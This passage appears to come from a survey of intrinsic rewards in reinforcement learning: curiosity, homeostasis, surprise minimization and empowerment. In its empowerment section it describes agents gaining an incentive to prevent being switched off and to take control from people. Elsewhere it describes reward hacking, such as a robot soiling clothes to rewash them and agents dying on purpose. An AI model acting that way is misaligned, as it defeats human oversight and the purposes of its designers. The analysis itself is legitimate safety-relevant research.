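Bhaskara and Wang derive their reward from a different goal, which is to reduce the model's error on everything the agent has seen so far. Computed directly, this would mean re-evaluating the whole history after every update. Write $e_j(\theta_t)$ for the error of the model at step $t$ on the transition from step $j$. The total improvement over $T$ steps, without discounting, is

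$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\sum_{j \le t}\big[e_j(\theta_t) - e_j(\theta_{t+1})\big] = \sum_{j=0}^{T}\big[e_j(\theta_j) - e_j(\theta_{T+1})\big]$$

For each transition, every intermediate error appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is the error when the agent made the transition, minus the error on it at the end of training. The agent can't know the final error in advance, so the critic network $\phi$ estimates it, and the reward is

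$$r_i = e(x_t, a_t \mid \theta_t) - \phi(x_t, a_t)$$

Schmidhuber's one-step reward directly subtracts the error left after each update, whereas the critic averages those errors over many visits and similar situations. If the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the reward there stays too high and the agent keeps returning, which provides more data to correct the estimate. Using the critic requires one extra network.

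Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a grid of 30 × 30 cells. Each of the 450 cells in the left half has a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and neighbouring patterns are shifted copies of each other, so the model can generalize. The cells in the right half show a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts on the random side of the boundary and moves one cell at a time for 35,000 steps. The table gives the model's final error on the left half, averaged over five runs.

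| Reward | Final error |
| --- | --- |
| Curiosity-Critic with the true noise level | 1.74 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| RND on the pixels | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

One-step learning progress did worse than random moves, as expected from a method that rewards training on noise. The two RND results show how strongly RND's performance depends on the input used to compute novelty. The 200 random pixels can form about $10^{60}$ patterns, so every picture in the right half is new.

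Curiosity-Critic also reduced the error quickly, bringing it below 3 after 13,400 steps, while RND on positions took 21,700. The critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true noise level by step 400, long before the world model had finished learning. Even so, the agent spent only 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 95% for the agent given the true noise level.

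Random moves are a strong baseline here because no walls keep the agent out of the learnable half. The grid is also much simpler than a game or a camera image, and Bhaskara and Wang haven't tested the method on either. They did not compare it with LPM, ensembles or VIME, so we don't yet know which remedy is best. A builder who can run several models has good reason to start with ensemble disagreement. LPM is the better-tested choice for an agent that works from images and can run only one forward model.

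### The alarm environment

The remedies above are meant to keep the agent from being rewarded for noise. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* examines the harder problem of whether an agent that has found the optimal policy for its intrinsic reward will have gathered the most informative experience it could.

An alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent's first action commits it permanently to one of two modes. In inspection mode, the first observation reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and a display then stays off. In play mode, the agent doesn't find this out in advance, but the display keeps running. It shows a digit that the agent chooses with buttons and a colour that changes at random. The agent knows from the start how the display works. If the alarm rings, the agent can observe it in either mode.

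The paper compares policies by testing whether the records from one can be used to simulate the records from another. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if someone with A's records could simulate B's without knowing which world is the true one. The simulation may use randomness. Given enough of A's records, the simulated records must match the statistics of B's real ones as closely as desired in every possible world.

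Records from inspection mode pass this test because the forger can copy the alarm observations and make up the colours with coin flips. Records from play mode fail it because, for any moment $t$, a playing agent sees the same things up to $t$ whether the alarm never rings or rings only after $t$. The correct answers differ between these two worlds, so any forged answer is wrong at least half the time in one of them. If the agent inspects with probability $s$, the worst-case error is $(1-s)/2$, and waiting longer does not reduce it.

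Three familiar kinds of reward lead the agent to skip the inspection:

- A count bonus of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is how often the agent has already seen an observation, favours the display because the inspecting agent sees the same blank observation almost every time. Over 1,000 steps, inspection earns at most 65.3 and a playing agent can earn at least 85.3. Every best policy skips inspection once the agent is scored over 64 steps or more.
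- Surprisal favours the display because each random colour is worth one bit. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that makes play mode worth about 50 bits more than inspection, and the preference holds for every discount factor between 0 and 1.
- Empowerment, which measures how much information the agent's actions can carry about a later observation, is one bit whenever the agent can set the digit and zero when the display is off. The agent therefore keeps the display running for the sake of control it has no use for.

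These preferences are harmful because the agent must commit at the start. If it could inspect later, it might still do so once a bonus had faded. The results also describe the best policy for each reward, and an agent may have tried inspection during its many training attempts.

### Which rewards for learning succeed

Information gain passes the alarm test if the agent discounts its rewards, because inspection delivers information sooner. Without discounting, it can't distinguish between the policies. The paper assigns a probability of one half to an alarm that never rings, one quarter to the shortest delay, one eighth to the next, and so on. These beliefs have an entropy of 2 bits, and every policy eventually gains both bits. As a long silence continues, an agent that keeps playing becomes more confident that the alarm won't ring. Its average uncertainty approaches zero, although in the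 worst case its answer is no better than a guess.

Some rewards for changes in belief fail for another reason. The paper compares four of them in a world with four unknown bits. One action reveals all four at once, while another reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. These are the total rewards without discounting, where $p$ is the agent's belief after an observation and $q$ its belief before:

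| Reward for a change of belief | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information gain, $\sum p \log_2 (p/q)$ | 4 | 3 |
| Brier, $\sum (p-q)^2$ | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger, $\sum (\sqrt p - \sqrt q)^2$ | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute, $\sum \lvert p-q \rvert$ | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The Hellinger and absolute rewards favour the action that reveals less. They add up how much the beliefs change at each step, so the agent gets more reward for reaching the answer in many small steps than in one. Expected information gain and Brier rewards depend only on the starting and final beliefs. Anyone using another distance to measure belief change should check that splitting the same evidence into smaller pieces doesn't raise the total reward.

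Rewarding learning progress has a related problem. In another example, one button reveals a fact about the world and another shows the result of a coin that the environment flips only once. Pressing either button again repeats its first result. A learner that can't tell in advance which button is informative gets equally compressible records from both, so rewarding better compression can't favour the informative one. For any fixed learner of this kind, there is at least one assignment of the buttons under which an optimal policy presses the coin button. Rewarding information gain about the world avoids this problem, but only because the designer has told the agent what counts as a fact about the world.

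*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* proves two positive results. The first covers information gain and Brier rewards without discounting. If the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each a probability above zero, a policy that explores strictly better always has a higher return. With finitely many worlds, a small average error means a small error in every world, because no world's error can exceed the average divided by the smallest prior probability. The theorem doesn't apply to the alarm because its delay can take infinitely many values.

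The second result works for any set of worlds. List experiments the agent could perform, in enough variety to approximate every possible one, and let $\ell_j(\pi)$ be the error that remains when a forger tries to reproduce experiment $j$ from unlimited records of policy $\pi$. The score

$$J(\pi) = 1 - \sum_j w_j\,\ell_j(\pi)$$

with positive weights $w_j$ that sum to 1, is higher whenever one policy explores strictly better than another. In the alarm environment, it is highest exactly for the policies that always inspect. Unfortunately, the paper also proves that no algorithm can compute such a score in general, so it serves as a standard for judging other rewards and can't be given to an agent directly.

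A version of forgery error limited to a few steps is computable. Policies were tested on how well they reproduced experiments one step longer than those used to choose them. Across 22 small sets of worlds, policies chosen for low average forgery error beat policies chosen for the Brier reward in 18 cases, tied in two and lost in two. This is weak support, because the paper reports that an earlier benchmark produced no wins over Brier and that the final comparisons were developed after the results were known. No one has yet turned the score into a reward that an agent can learn from in a large environment.

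## Rewards for stability, predictability and control

Rewards for novelty, error and information all draw an agent towards what it doesn't yet know. But a robot also has to keep its battery charged, stay on its feet and remain able to act, and it may learn nothing new by doing so. Other intrinsic rewards therefore encourage an agent to keep its internal variables near their targets, make its surroundings predictable or stay in control of what happens next.

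### Reward as the reduction of a drive

Clark Hull's theory that behaviour serves bodily needs has a modern mathematical version. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an agent's internal state $H$ by variables $h_1, \dots, h_N$, such as energy and temperature. Each has a target $h_i^*$. The drive is the distance from the targets,

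$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

where $n$ and $m$ control how steeply the drive grows. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

$$r_i = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

Suppose energy $h$ is the only variable, its target is 100, and the drive is $(100-h)^2/100$. A meal adds 20 to the agent's energy.

| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
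| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

At 90 the meal earns nothing because it takes the agent as far above the target as it was below. In general, a meal of size $K$ earns $K(2d-K)/100$ when the agent is $d$ units short. For a given $d$, the reward is highest when the meal exactly fills the gap. Several older models instead multiply the size of the meal by the agent's hunger. Keramati and Gutkin show that this is a linear approximation of their reward, which leaves out the penalty for overshooting.

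A task reward of 20 per meal would be the same for the hundredth meal as for the first, so the agent would never have a reason to stop eating. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a laundry robot rewarded for cleaning, which might soil clean clothes so that it can wash them again. Rewarding drive reduction removes this incentive. If soiling the clothes raises the drive from 0 to 36 and washing them returns it to 0 one step later, the robot receives a reward of $-36$ and then $36$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted sum is $-36 + 0.99 \times 36 = -0.36$.

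That small loss is what makes the whole scheme work. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})\big] = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D(H_t)$$

The agent can't change its starting drive $D(H_0)$, so it maximizes its return by keeping its drive low from then on. Keramati and Gutkin prove this equivalence for any discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Without discounting, the last term vanishes and the return depends only on the first and last drives, so a detour through near-starvation doesn't reduce it.

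The equation has two practical consequences. First, at $\gamma = 0.99$, a constant drive of 36 incurs a penalty of only 0.36 per step, which a modest task reward can outweigh. A reward of $-D(H_{t+1})$ at every step leads to the same optimal policies and makes the penalty easier to see. Second, the seemingly harmless change to $D(H_t) - \gamma D(H_{t+1})$ makes the reward useless, because its discounted sum is then $D(H_0)$ whatever the agent does.

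### Anticipation, overeating and competing needs

Hull's theory did not easily explain why animals act before a need arises. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, and a distinctive cue came before each injection. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Simulated agents rewarded for drive reduction learned the same response, because warming up early reduces the total deviation from normal temperature afterward.

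Digestion takes time, so the reward has to come from an estimate of an outcome's effect on the body. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals make this estimate from taste and smell. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. An agent that overestimates an outcome's benefit seeks too much of it.

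To model overeating, they add a constant $T$ to the reward for very palatable food, and their simulated agent then settles above its target. With $T = 5$ in the example above, a meal at energy 100 gives a reward of $1$ instead of $-4$, and meals give a positive reward whenever energy is below 102.5. Similarly, a robot that gets a homeostatic reward for its battery level and a task reward for docking has a reason to dock even when its battery is full.

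Learning about danger by trial and error is risky if the danger is fatal. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its target and could move one unit up or down at a time. In a million steps it never strayed further than 40 units, because long runs of random steps in one direction are unlikely and the agent learns from past penalties whenever it turns back. Among 100,000 agents that took 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61. These results are only mildly reassuring for a robot, because its battery drains by itself and recharges only at a charger, which makes straying much easier than recovering.

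When an agent has several needs, the exponents determine how they interact. Keramati and Gutkin choose $n > m > 1$. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, if an agent is 2 units short of food, one unit of food lowers its drive from 4 to 1, which gives a reward of 3. If the agent is also 3 units short of water, the same food gives a reward of only 0.79, while a unit of water gives 4.19, so the agent drinks first. With $m = 1$ the needs would add up, and thirst would not affect the value of food. Needs compete in animals too, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

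These values of $n$ and $m$ also make the agent cautious, because the drive grows more than proportionally with the deviation. With the squared drive of the energy example, a constant deviation of 10 produces a drive of 1. A one-in-ten chance of a deviation of 100, and otherwise no deviation, has the same average deviation but an average drive of 10.

Keramati and Gutkin's simulations are small, and most of them track a single internal variable. More recent work applies their theory to several nutrients. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* combines it with deep learning, and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to the brain's response to salt. Both are attempts to explain animals, so they provide only limited evidence of how well a robot would balance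 its battery, its temperature and a task.

### Minimizing surprise

Keramati and Gutkin point out that a drive can be interpreted as a surprisal. If the probability of normally finding an animal in state $H$ is proportional to $e^{-D(H)}$, then $-\ln p(H)$ equals the drive plus a constant. In the energy example, this distribution is a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of about 7, so an energy of 40 is about 52 bits more surprising than an energy of 100. A homeostatic agent therefore avoids surprise, but it measures surprise against a fixed distribution that evolution or a designer supplied.

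Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, let the agent supply the distribution itself. SMiRL stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, and it works like this:

1. During an episode, the agent fits a probability distribution $p_\theta$ to the states it has visited so far.
2. After each action, its reward is the log-probability of the new state under that distribution, $r_i = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$, so familiar states earn more.
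3. The agent adds the new state to its record and refits the distribution.
4. The policy receives $\theta$ and the time along with the state, so it can take into account how its present behaviour changes what will be familiar later.

For the game *Tetris*, the distribution consists of a separate probability for each square of the board. If a square has held a block in 10% of the states so far, the agent loses 3.3 bits of reward when it finds the square filled and 0.15 bits when it finds it empty. An agent that keeps the board nearly empty makes nearly empty boards familiar, so it loses little reward later.

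The policy can take initially surprising actions if they make later states more predictable. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that builds a shelter. Building is unfamiliar at first, but the shelter then protects the robot from changing weather for the rest of the episode.

The SMiRL agent trained without a task reward in worlds that tend to get worse if it does nothing. On a *Tetris* board 4 squares wide and 10 high, with pieces of three squares, it learned near-perfect play with no deaths, matching an agent trained directly to avoid losing. In two scenarios from *Doom*, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground, and another learned to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. The novelty-seeking methods ICM and RND got worse at *Tetris* over time because they kept creating new patterns of blocks.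 They also made the humanoid jump off the cliff and the pedestal.

Some of this success depended on how the researchers set up the episodes. In *Doom*, the SMiRL agent at first learned to die as soon as possible, because each death returned it to a familiar starting state, so the researchers had to make it invulnerable during training. In *Tetris*, it stacked pieces in a single tower to end the game early, so the researchers cleared the board after each loss but let the episode and the record of states continue. SMiRL therefore teaches an agent to survive only when death leads to less predictable states than survival does.

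### Unstable and calm worlds

SMiRL produces active behaviour in an unstable world because the agent's surroundings keep changing if it does nothing. When pieces keep falling or enemies keep firing, the agent needs skill to keep its surroundings predictable. In a calm world, it can do this by standing still. In the three rooms described earlier, an agent rewarded for low surprisal would avoid the screen, where each picture has a surprisal of 10 bits, and could stay in the empty room indefinitely.

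Berseth and colleagues propose a way to tell whether an agent's world is stable or unstable. They estimate how much RND and SMiRL each change the entropy of the visited states, relative to random behaviour, and add the two changes. A negative sum means that the agent can reduce entropy by more than it can raise it, which they take as a sign of an unstable world.

| Game | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Sum |
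| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assault | +11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Space Invaders | +1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Gravitar | +30.8 | −26.5 | +4.3 |
| Berzerk | +17.2 | −2.9 | +14.3 |

The figures are averages over only three runs, but differences as large as those for *Assault* and *Berzerk* are unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the Atari games used to test exploration have no clear negative gap, and Berseth and colleagues expect SMiRL to do poorly on them.

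Minimizing surprise can also require exploration. In a maze with pursuing enemies, an agent trained with SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to reach a safe room whose doors moved between episodes. With an added count bonus, the agent learned to search for the doors, and it met more surprise early on but much less later. The two rewards don't cancel out because SMiRL measures surprise within one episode, while the bonus uses counts kept across all episodes.

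Adding SMiRL as a bonus to a task reward sped up learning in *Doom* and in a walking task, and it reduced falls. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) used the bonus in a simulation of energy pricing. With the bonus weighted at about 0.12, energy use was steadier than under the task reward alone. These tasks suit the bonus because the designer mostly wants nothing unusual to happen.

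A designer who doesn't know whether an environment is calm or unstable could let the agent find out. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) first shows why neither minimizing nor maximizing surprise is enough on its own. In a static maze, the agent that minimized surprise stood still, while the one that maximized it found the goal. The results were reversed in a world of randomly moving butterflies, where the minimizing agent caught butterflies because each catch left fewer things moving, and the maximizing agent avoided them.

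Their adaptive agent chooses one of the two rewards at the start of each episode and treats the choice as a slot-machine problem. The score for a choice is

$$f = \left|\frac{H_{\text{agent}} - H_{\text{random}}}{H_{\text{random}}}\right|$$

where $H_{\text{agent}}$ is the entropy of the states the agent visited in the episode and $H_{\text{random}}$ is the entropy under random behaviour. If random behaviour gives an entropy of 10, and the agent can either lower it to 4 or raise it to 12, the scores are 0.6 and 0.2 and the agent learns to minimize. The reasoning is that a large change in either direction requires control over the world.

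The adaptive agent maximized surprise in the maze and minimized it in *Tetris* and on a large map with butterflies, where it caught more than half of them. But on a small map, where even a random agent caught most of the butterflies, it learned to avoid them. The score measures how much the agent can change the entropy, regardless of whether the change is useful. Catching butterflies and avoiding them changed the entropy by about the same amount on the small map, so the score didn't favor catching them. In simplified versions of *Space Invaders* and *Seaquest*, agents trained on the task had about the same entropy as random ones, so neither maximizing nor minimizing surprise was a good guide to playing well.

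### The dark room

The agent standing still in the maze illustrates what philosophers and neuroscientists call the dark-room problem. The problem arose as an objection to predictive processing, the theory that the mind's central aim is to minimize errors in predicting its own experience. In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) argue that a creature could achieve this by going somewhere nothing happens. People and animals don't spend their lives in dark rooms, so minimizing prediction error can't be all they want. The same objection applies to any machine rewarded for correctly predicting what comes next, and possibly to language models rewarded for confidence in their own answers.

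The objection mainly targets the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things act to keep surprise low. In active inference, the theory's account of behaviour, the agent minimizes two quantities, according to *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020). Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise, and minimizing it makes the agent's beliefs fit what it observes. Expected free energy concerns the future, and minimizing it selects actions that lead to preferred outcomes.

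*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) answers the objection, and *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* summarizes the answer. Surprise always depends on a model, and an animal's model includes prior beliefs about the kind of life it leads. Some are innate, such as the expectation that it won't be dehydrated or short of blood sugar. A hungry animal in a dark room receives very predictable light and sound, but starving contradicts its prior beliefs and is therefore highly surprising. In the energy example, an energy of 40 is as bad as five new pictures on the screen.

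A small calculation shows how the reply works. In a common form, the expected free energy of an action is

$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p^*(x)\big] - \text{expected information gain}$$

where $x$ is what the agent will observe and $p^*$ is the distribution of observations it prefers, or "expects" in the sense of the theory. Suppose an agent in a dark room will certainly stay hungry there. Next door is a kitchen that has food with probability one half, and going in would settle the question, which is worth 1 bit. The agent takes the action with the lower $G$.

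| Preferred probability of being fed | $G$ for staying | $G$ for going to the kitchen | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 3.32 | 0.74 | Go |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Go |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.74 | Stay |

In the first row the agent leaves because it expects to be fed. In the second it has no preference and leaves out of curiosity. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, rely on this curiosity effect when they argue that minimizing prediction error over the long term naturally leads to curious actions. In the third row the agent stays because it prefers to be hungry in the dark. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* accepts this consequence, noting that humans don't expect to spend long periods in a dark room but a bat might.

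The reply therefore works if the agent has suitable preferences, which evolution can provide in animals. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark add that people also acquire goals through habit and from parents and peers. A machine's designer has to write $p^*$. Berseth and colleagues observe that many methods based on active inference encode the task reward as this prior distribution. If so, the theory offers a principled way to combine a task reward with information gain, but the designer still has to specify the agent's goal.

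The curiosity term doesn't guarantee exploration either. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent meant to explore and improve its model of the world. The agent prefers transitions that its model already predicts with confidence, so under the conventional objective it would stay where it was and choose the actions from which it expected to learn least. The researchers had to adjust a scaling parameter to make it choose informative actions.

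Critics also doubt that the reply explains human motivation. Sun and Firestone point to people who dance, ride rollercoasters, give to charity and read poetry, and they deny that all such behaviour is useful exploration. The theory can account for riding rollercoasters by assuming that people have a prior belief that they ride them, but an assumption of this kind could account for any behaviour. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls the principle almost tautological and, as a mathematical statement, unfalsifiable. It compares the principle to the principle of least action in physics, which can be used to simulate throwing a ball but not to learn how to throw one. Klein's *What do predictive coders want?* argues that the free energy principle may avoid the dark room only by becoming a highly idealized model that is literally false.

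An artificial agent that minimizes surprise needs either preferences strong enough to make it leave a dark, unchanging room or an environment that keeps disturbing it. This is true whether or not brains minimize surprise, so an engineer can leave that dispute open.

### Empowerment

A third way to reward an agent without sending it after surprise is to pay it for being in control. Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures how much information an agent's actions can carry about what it observes next. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the definition for a state $s$ as

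$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} I(A; S' \mid s), \qquad I(A;S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)$$

where $A$ is the action and $S'$ the next state. The first entropy is high when many different things could happen next. The second is low when the agent's action determines which of them does. Empowerment therefore requires both variety and reliability.

For example, an agent in a 3 × 3 grid of cells can move up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it hits a wall. Nothing is random, so its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it could end up in.

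| Starting cell | Possible cells after one move | Empowerment (bits) | Possible cells after two moves | Empowerment (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |
| Middle of a side | 4 | 2 | 7 | 2.81 |
| Centre | 4 | 2 | 9 | 3.17 |

An agent that looks one move ahead avoids corners but has no preference between the centre and the sides. If it looks two moves ahead, it prefers the centre. If the floor were so slippery that every move went in a random direction, both entropies would be 2 bits and empowerment would be zero. Empowerment is also zero in the screen room, so a noisy TV that the agent can't influence doesn't attract it.

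Empowerment calculated over several steps can reveal control that one-step values don't show. In one of Belikov's examples, an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, then sees 1 if its choices differed and 0 if they matched. The one-step values are zero because neither choice alone carries any information about the result, but the two-step empowerment is 1 bit because the two choices together determine it.

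### Estimating control with an inverse model

Counting outcomes is impossible when the states are camera images. Belikov describes a common solution, which starts from the fact that mutual information can be written in either direction:

$$I(A;S' \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid S', s)$$

The agent knows its own policy $\pi$, so it can compute the first term for the actions it takes. For the second, it trains an inverse model $q(a \mid s, s')$ to guess the action from the states before and after it, as ICM does. This gives a lower bound,

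$$\mathcal{E}(s) \;\ge\; I_\pi(A;S' \mid s) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a \mid s, s') - \log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

and the expression in square brackets becomes the reward. The right-hand gap is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the actions and the model's, so it closes as the inverse model improves. The left-hand gap closes if the policy chooses its actions in the proportions that carry the most information.

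At the centre of the grid, an agent that picks each move with probability ¼ and has a perfect inverse model earns $\log_2 1 - \log_2 \tfrac14 = 2$ bits. On the slippery floor, even the best inverse model assigns each move probability ¼, so the reward is zero. Predicting actions is usually easier than predicting states. From the centre, for example, the agent could reach any of four cells, but only one move leads to each.

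With continuous actions, a motor command can take any value. If the world also responds without noise, the agent can in theory transmit unlimited information through a single action. It can also raise its reward by making larger movements. As a precaution, Belikov recommends limiting the range of actions or adding noise to the actions or observations.

### Learning distinguishable skills

Rewarding control over many steps leads to a further difficulty. An agent normally reacts to each new state, so finding the probability of a whole sequence of actions means averaging over every path it might have taken. Skill discovery avoids this calculation by choosing a label for the behaviour in advance. DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", is a well-known method of this kind:

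1. At the start of an episode, the agent draws a skill number $z$ at random, with equal probability for each skill.
2. The policy receives $z$ as an extra input and keeps it for the whole episode.
3. A second network, the discriminator $q$, tries to guess $z$ from the states the agent visits.
4. The agent's reward is $\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$.

This has the same form as the empowerment bound, with the skill number in place of the action. With four equally likely skills, $p(z)$ is ¼. An untrained discriminator that assigns each skill a probability of ¼ yields a reward of 0. If it assigns the right skill a probability of 0.7, the reward is 1.49 bits, and the maximum is 2 bits. A curious policy competes with its forward model, but these two networks cooperate, because the policy earns more reward by making each skill easier for the discriminator to recognize.

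On the 3 × 3 grid, four skills that each go to a different corner would earn 2 bits at the end of the episode. Four skills that end in any other four cells would earn the same, because the reward depends only on telling the skills apart. An agent with many sensors can therefore earn the reward with skills that differ only trivially. A designer who wants skills that cover more ground can specify which differences matter by restricting the discriminator's input, for example to the agent's position, or by also rewarding the distance between the places where the skills end.

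A second policy can choose among the resulting skills to solve a task, which may take far fewer decisions than choosing every movement. This helps only if at least one of the skills leads towards the task. According to Hugessen and colleagues, a 2022 method by Zhao and colleagues trains one agent on two sets of skills, one that raises surprise and one that lowers it, and switches between them at fixed intervals. Training both sets makes it more likely that some of the skills will suit a given world.

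### The price of keeping options open

An agent rewarded for control can get stuck just as a curious one can. If the four buttons in the lamp room produce four different colours, an agent that presses them at random receives 2 bits of reward at every step. At $\gamma = 0.99$ its return is 200 bits, while information gain yields at most 7.9 bits in the same room and then stops. Belikov compares this to an addictive computer game, which has many states and responds predictably. He also imagines a robot that fills a notebook with random symbols, since each mark is a choice that an observer can later read. Two agents can reward each other in a similar way if one sends random messages and the other repeats them.

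Belikov thinks no change to the reward is likely to solve this problem, and suggests changing the environment instead. If every action uses energy, and the agent's movements become unreliable when its energy runs low, then low energy reduces empowerment. The agent therefore has a reason to leave its toy and recharge, even without a target battery level. This is still a proposal for future experiments. The change would interrupt the button-pressing but might not end it, because the agent could return to the lamp room after every recharge.

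The more serious risk is that completing a task usually leaves the agent with fewer options. Suppose an agent is one step from a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If it stays where it is, it keeps 2 bits of empowerment at every step. With a bonus weight of $\beta$, never finishing is worth $200\beta$, so the agent will not finish if $\beta$ is above 0.005. In the alarm environment, empowerment likewise favoured a controllable display over the one action that would have been informative.

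When an agent is switched off, it can no longer act, so its empowerment falls to zero. If it can foresee that someone is about to switch it off and can prevent this, doing so raises its return. This incentive exists even if nobody gave the agent a survival goal. It is harmless in a grid world with no off switch, but it matters more as agents get better at predicting what people will do.

An empowered agent can also control other people and agents. Belikov suggests that agents that each maximize their own empowerment may compete with or dominate one another, though they might also cooperate. One alternative he lists is to reward an agent for increasing the control that others have. This reward gives the agent less reason to take control away from people, but it still counts every closed option as a loss. For example, an assistant rewarded only for keeping a person's options open would have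 a reason to stop her from signing a contract she wants to sign.

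## How agents behave when curiosity is their only reward

The most direct way to find out what an intrinsic reward encourages is to train an agent on it without the task reward. Burda and colleagues did this with prediction error in a study of 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong*, two physics simulations, and the nine-room maze with and without its television. The agents learned from curiosity alone in all of these except the mazes.

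### Why dying is boring

In most games, the learning algorithm receives a signal when an episode ends and counts no reward after that point. This means that even a constant reward, which carries no information about how well the agent is playing, can produce skilled play. If an agent gets 1 per step and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.99$, its total discounted reward is 100 if it survives forever and 9.6 if it dies after ten steps, so it learns to survive. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, surviving is enough for a high score. A constant negative reward would instead teach the agent to die as soon as possible.

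Prediction error is never negative, so an agent rewarded for it might play well only because surviving longer earns more reward. Burda and colleagues therefore removed the signal that marks the end of a game, a precaution they say earlier experiments without task rewards had neglected. The return then continues into the next game, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward of 1 per step adds up to 100 whatever the agent does.

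In "Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning", agents rewarded only for curiosity still learned to avoid dying. Death sends the agent back to the start of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well, so it earns little reward there. Unlike a homeostatic agent, it has no internal variable to regulate.

Removing the signal also makes an agent more willing to take risks. In their paper on RND, Burda and colleagues imagine a player, Alice, attempting a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. We can put numbers on her choice. Suppose she earns 1 per step where she is and would earn 2 per step in the secret room, but has only a 40% chance of getting there alive. If she dies, she needs 100 steps to get back and earns 0.1 per step on the way. Staying would be worth 100.

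- If death ends the return, the attempt is worth $0.4 \times 200 = 80$, so she shouldn't try.
- If the return continues, dying is still worth about 43. The attempt is then worth $0.4 \times 200 + 0.6 \times 43 \approx 106$, so she should.

Experiments on *Montezuma's Revenge* are consistent with this reasoning. Agents trained on RND's bonus alone found more rooms when their returns continued past death, and one run found 21 of the first level's 24 rooms. Four of the five runs in the best setting reached a score of 6,700 but didn't sustain it, because collecting the same objects earned little bonus once the novelty had worn off.

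### What the curious agents learned

The curious agents beat random play in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on the features. For most of training, the range was 67% to 71%. If a curious agent were equally likely to do better or worse than random play, it would do better in at least 36 of 48 games (75%) about once in 2,800 tries. So the effect is real, though random play is easy to beat.

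In *Breakout*, an agent driven only by curiosity can still score points. As the ball knocks out bricks, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated and harder to predict, while losing the last life restores the familiar wall. The agent therefore has a reason to keep hitting the ball, and it scores points as a by-product. In *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, however, the curious agent did worse than random play.

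In *Super Mario Bros.*, Burda and colleagues' agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The earlier agent of Pathak and colleagues, also trained on curiosity alone, had never got past a pit on the first level. Burda and colleagues used PPO, trained about 100 times longer, and found that 2,048 parallel copies of the game worked much better than 128. The earlier agent therefore failed to pass the pit because of how it was trained, not because of its reward.

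Agents also learned skills in two physics simulations, which had no levels to discover. In one, the agent learned to intercept and strike two balls with a paddle. In the other, it controlled a four-legged robot called Ant and learned something like walking. The usual task reward for Ant measures progress along a track, but a curious agent could walk in any direction, so the researchers had no good measure of how well it was doing.

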